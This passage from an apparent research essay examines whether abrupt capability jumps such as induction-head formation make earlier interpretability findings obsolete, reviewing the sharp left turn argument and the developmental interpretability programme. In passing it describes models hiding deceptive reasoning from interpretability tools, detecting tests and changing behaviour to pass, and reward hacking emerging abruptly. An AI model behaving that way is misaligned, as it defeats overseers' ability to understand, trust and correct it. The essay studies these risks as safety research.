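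One of these researchers later described the sharp left turn as a special case of a more widely accepted account of AI risk. That account still assumes that abilities generalize far and that people fail to intervene, but it doesn't require a discrete jump or require earlier techniques to become fundamentally inadequate. Those techniques only have to fail in some way on more powerful systems, for example because interpretability tools miss deceptive reasoning.

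This reassessment makes the problem look more tractable in one respect. If a tool merely missed something, researchers might only need to use it more thoroughly, rather than find a different kind of tool, as they would if it were unsuitable in principle. But it also means a tool can miss deceptive reasoning without any jump in capability, so a smooth capability curve would not be enough to reassure a developer.

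The same researchers suggested how a discrete transition could happen. A system might improve steadily at many skills while the lack of one skill holds it back. Once it acquires that skill, the others become much more effective. Their examples include situational awareness, a system's knowledge of its own place in the world and of how it is trained and deployed.

### From a sudden jump to obsolete findings

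Applied to interpretability, the worry becomes an argument with three premises:

1. The new capability appears abruptly.
2. An abrupt change in capability means that the model's internals have been reorganised.
3. Reorganisation makes earlier findings about the internals void.

If all three are true, a sharp jump makes earlier understanding obsolete.

Induction appears abruptly, at least compared with the rest of training, and the choice of metric doesn't create the jump. It is less clear that the jump means the model has reorganised, because small, steady changes can produce a sudden improvement when a circuit's parts depend on one another. Baherwani and colleagues closed most of the gap between two Pythia checkpoints by imposing 16 attention patterns on the earlier one, so the earlier model already had much of what it needed. This resembles the case in which one missing skill holds back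 the rest.

A jump can still coincide with wider changes. In the two-layer model that Wang and colleagues studied, several heads unrelated to induction had also changed function by the end of training. But such changes can happen without a jump. In larger models, individual heads kept changing function long after the induction circuit had formed. Someone who re-examined a model only after visible jumps would miss these later changes.

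The claim that reorganisation voids earlier findings has had the least direct testing. Elhage and colleagues first described the induction circuit in small, fully trained models, and Olsson and colleagues then used that description to study how the circuit formed. So nobody had published an interpretation of a model before its jump, relied on it, and then found out whether it still held.

Later studies compared checkpoints from before and after the jump and found that some descriptions stay accurate longer than others. But these researchers could study the finished model before choosing what to look for. Chang and Bergen, for example, knew that word-pair statistics matter early in training, so they could search for the weights responsible. An investigator working before the jump would have had to decide which findings to rely on without this advantage.

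Soares's brain-scanning example also describes a different kind of obsolescence from the one in the argument. The visual cortex still processes images after the species learns mathematics, so the scientists' earlier findings remain true, but they don't help explain the new ability. Similarly, an account of a model's word-pair predictions is still largely accurate after the induction jump, but it doesn't explain why the model now predicts "Dursley" after "Mrs".

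If a jump in capability makes earlier findings false, researchers have to check each one again, because anyone who relies on them may make mistakes. If the findings are still true but incomplete, researchers can keep them and concentrate on what is new. But they first have to realise that something is missing, and they can't learn that from an accurate account of the old abilities.

### An abrupt change that researchers could explain

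A capability can appear suddenly without being too strange or complicated to understand. Induction appears abruptly, yet researchers can explain its basic mechanism with two heads and a sequence of four tokens, and they can trace it to the weights in small models.

One counterexample disproves only the claim that abrupt changes can never be understood. Researchers may have been able to explain this one because it was unusually simple. The explanation is also incomplete, since in Redwood's tests on a tiny model, the simple account missed much of what induction heads do.

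The explanation also took time. GPT-2 came out in 2019 and has induction heads, but Elhage and colleagues did not describe them until 2021. The delay did no harm here, but it would be a serious problem if people had to understand a dangerous capability before it was used. The third part of the sharp left turn claim is that they would not understand it in time.

The delay was much shorter for later models. Once researchers knew what an induction head does, they could write a program that scores every head in a new transformer for that behavior, without repeating the original analysis. Later jumps of a given kind may therefore be much less dangerous for interpretability than the first. This advantage exists only if the same mechanism recurs. Olsson and colleagues quote an earlier argument that if circuits were different in every network, researchers would have to focus on a few important models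 and hope that these stopped changing every year.

### A warning and an opportunity

Olsson and colleagues take both sides of this question seriously. They warn that discontinuous changes make it harder for researchers and society to prepare, and that undesired behaviour could appear abruptly, citing earlier evidence that reward hacking can emerge in a phase change.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" treats the induction jump as a rare chance to study a sudden change in capability closely. The jump occurs in small models, within a short part of training, and affects an ability that people care about. The paper calls it a possible "Rosetta stone" because it connects three subjects that researchers usually study separately: circuits, the course of learning, and the broad statistical regularities in a model's loss. As far as its authors knew, no one had explained a phase change in machine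 learning mechanistically before.

When a capability appears suddenly, people have little time to react, but researchers can see which checkpoints to compare. That helps only if someone has saved checkpoints close enough together and developers wait for the analysis before they use the new capability.

### Understanding a model one transition at a time

A research programme called developmental interpretability builds on this opportunity. In *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) propose understanding a network by working out what each phase transition adds to it. Induction heads are one of their two main motivating examples. Hoogland also led the later study that used the local learning coefficient to divide a small transformer's training into stages.

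The proposal compares a trained network to an adult organism. Biologists can learn how a body works by studying the steps in which an embryo develops. Similarly, if important structures in a network form in recognisable steps, researchers could study them one at a time rather than all at once in the finished network. Each transition could then add to what researchers know instead of making it obsolete.

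Hoogland and colleagues give three reasons to focus on transitions: they occur in training, they should be easy to detect, and they may be similar across networks, much as one mouse's organs resemble another's. In practice, they aim to detect when a structural change happens, find the weights involved, and work out how the change fits with the rest of the network. In the best case, developers could prevent a dangerous capability from forming, or stop training if one begins to form.

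The proposal also lists four ways in which it could fail. The evidence on induction and later discoveries bears on all of them.

| Possible failure | What it would mean | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Too infrequent | Most important structures form gradually | Function vector heads strengthened gradually in Pythia |
| Too frequent | Researchers can't tell which transitions matter | Models seem to learn different skills at many different times |
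| Too large | Each transition involves most of the network | Two heads can perform induction, but other heads changed jobs too |
| Too isolated | Researchers can't combine the structures into an account of the whole model | Induction heads form part of larger algorithms, as in the sentence about John and Mary |

Hoogland and colleagues cite one experiment as evidence against the possibility that transitions are too large. In it, networks performed very well even though training could change their weights in only a few independent directions. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because one direction can involve a small change to every weight in the network. A change that is simple in this mathematical sense can still be spread across thousands of parts.

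The programme has since become an established line of work. Barez and colleagues list it among six current approaches to mechanistic interpretability, and *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tracking when circuits such as induction heads form and stabilise as one of the programme's core tasks. According to Lee and colleagues, researchers usually model training as an idealised Bayesian process, use singular learning theory to predict how development will proceed, and test the predictions on ordinarily trained networks. Lee and colleagues used this method to predict that a training example's influence would change over time and peak at transitions.

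### Are transitions a good target?

Timaeus, the organisation behind the programme, acknowledges that researchers don't yet know how common transitions are or whether they are a good target for alignment research. One critic questioned whether induction heads form in a phase transition at all. An S-shaped loss curve might instead mean that several parts of a circuit have to improve together.

In reply, a defender of the programme distinguished two meanings of the term. In a *dynamical* transition, one critical point, where the loss is locally flat, influences training for a while, and then another does. A *Bayesian* transition is the switch between solutions that singular learning theory describes. According to the theory, a dynamical transition to a solution with a lower loss and a higher local learning coefficient should, given enough data, have an underlying Bayesian transition. The defender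 was fairly confident that Bayesian transitions occur in realistic networks, but agreed that nobody had yet established this.

Which explanation is correct matters little to someone worried about sudden capabilities, because the jump is equally sudden either way. It matters more to the programme, whose measurements come from the Bayesian theory. Even so, the local learning coefficient distinguished meaningful stages in the two-layer transformer's training.

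Another concern was that a transition detector would go off constantly. The reply was that transitions probably vary in size and that researchers will find the largest ones first. Part of the reply was also that the programme could fail if a few transitions, such as induction, were obvious and the ones that matter for safety were too small to detect with reasonable effort. Induction is a poor guide to this risk because copying helps predict many tokens in ordinary text, while a tendency to deceive in rare situations would affect far fewer.

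John Wentworth, commenting on the original proposal, thought it understated the importance of transitions. He argued that when a model changes slowly, people can see where its behaviour is heading and have time to respond. Extrapolation fails when the change is sudden, so he considered sudden changes the most important to detect.

This is a good reason to give transitions priority, but it assumes that people are measuring the slow changes, which give them more time to respond only if they notice them. For example, the in-context learning score hardly changes after the jump, so it would not have shown the gradual rise of function vector heads in Pythia.

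Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, reviewed the proposal and called it one of the most interesting in the field, but she was not convinced that transitions should be its central object. She would put more emphasis on generalization, or how a network's behaviour extends beyond its training data. Singular learning theory might explain generalization whether or not training has transitions. Her suggestion also fits Soares's worry better, which is mainly about how abilities and goals extend to new situations.

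Kosoy identified two gaps in the theory. The link between ideal Bayesian learning and ordinary training is unproven, and the theory doesn't explain why particular designs, such as transformers, work so well. She thought that filling both gaps would make it the theory for understanding deep learning.

Daniel Murfet, one of the proposal's co-authors, was more hopeful. Asked about detecting structures before they take effect, he guessed that the information needed to understand a new structure is present at the transition itself, so researchers would not have to reconstruct every earlier step of training. If so, it would matter less if they had few useful findings from before a jump.

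### How the induction jump differs from a sharp left turn

Olsson and colleagues estimate that in large models the induction jump happens perhaps 1 to 2 per cent of the way through training. It occurs between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which implies a run of about 250 billion. In a run of 5 trillion tokens, a jump at the same token count would be over after 0.1 per cent of training.

Early in training, a model has few abilities, so there is little earlier understanding for a jump to overturn. A late jump could draw on many existing skills at once and affect many established circuits, and developers might already have based safety decisions on what they knew about those circuits. An early jump also takes less compute to study. Researchers can repeat it with a new random seed using about 2 per cent of the compute for a 250-billion-token run, while repeating a jump near the end would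 require almost the whole run.

The jump also produces one simple skill, which researchers can describe in familiar terms and test with repeated random tokens. A sharp left turn would improve many abilities, and researchers might have no suitable test for some of them. They would also have many more possible connections to check. Olsson and colleagues' 13-billion-weight model has 40 layers of 40 heads, which makes 1,248,000 pairs of heads in different layers. Knowing that induction uses a previous-token head narrows the search to a few of these pairs. If a jump changed most of the heads and nobody knew what those heads were doing, researchers couldn't narrow the search this way.

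The concepts could also be harder. People already understood the idea of "the token after the last occurrence of this one" before they found a head that uses it. Soares's first condition for interpretability is that the tools must work on difficult concepts. The work on Claude Haiku 3.5 took a modest step in this direction by extending the analysis of induction heads from exact tokens to features such as rhyme, although people already had the concept of rhyme too.

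The models in the induction research had no apparent reason to hide what they were doing. Olsson and colleagues report no evidence of mesa-optimization, a concern in which a model develops its own internal optimization process. A more capable model might detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour to pass. Barez and colleagues warn that common behavioural safety measures are not robust to such deception. Evidence from inside the model would then be more valuable but harder to confirm, because researchers usually check an interpretation by testing whether it predicts behaviour.

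Induction heads also can't show what a capability jump does to findings about a model's goals, because they have nothing comparable to a goal. One plan for a sharp left turn is to find a model with good goals beforehand and rely on it to preserve them. The tools could then fail during the jump without causing a disaster. Critics answer that a model might keep the same goals and still become dangerous, because greater ability gives it new ways to pursue them. An interpretation of its goals could therefore remain correct but no longer predict what it would do.

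The last difference is that induction heads form through changes to the weights. Soares expects many of the gains in a sharp left turn to come from outside the weights, just as much of what modern humans can do comes from culture rather than genes. An AI system might save notes and use them to develop better methods. In-context learning is a limited example of such a gain. If a system made its largest gains through its notes, there would be no new checkpoint to compare with the old one. Researchers' account of the weights could remain correct, but they would have to read the notes to find out what had changed.
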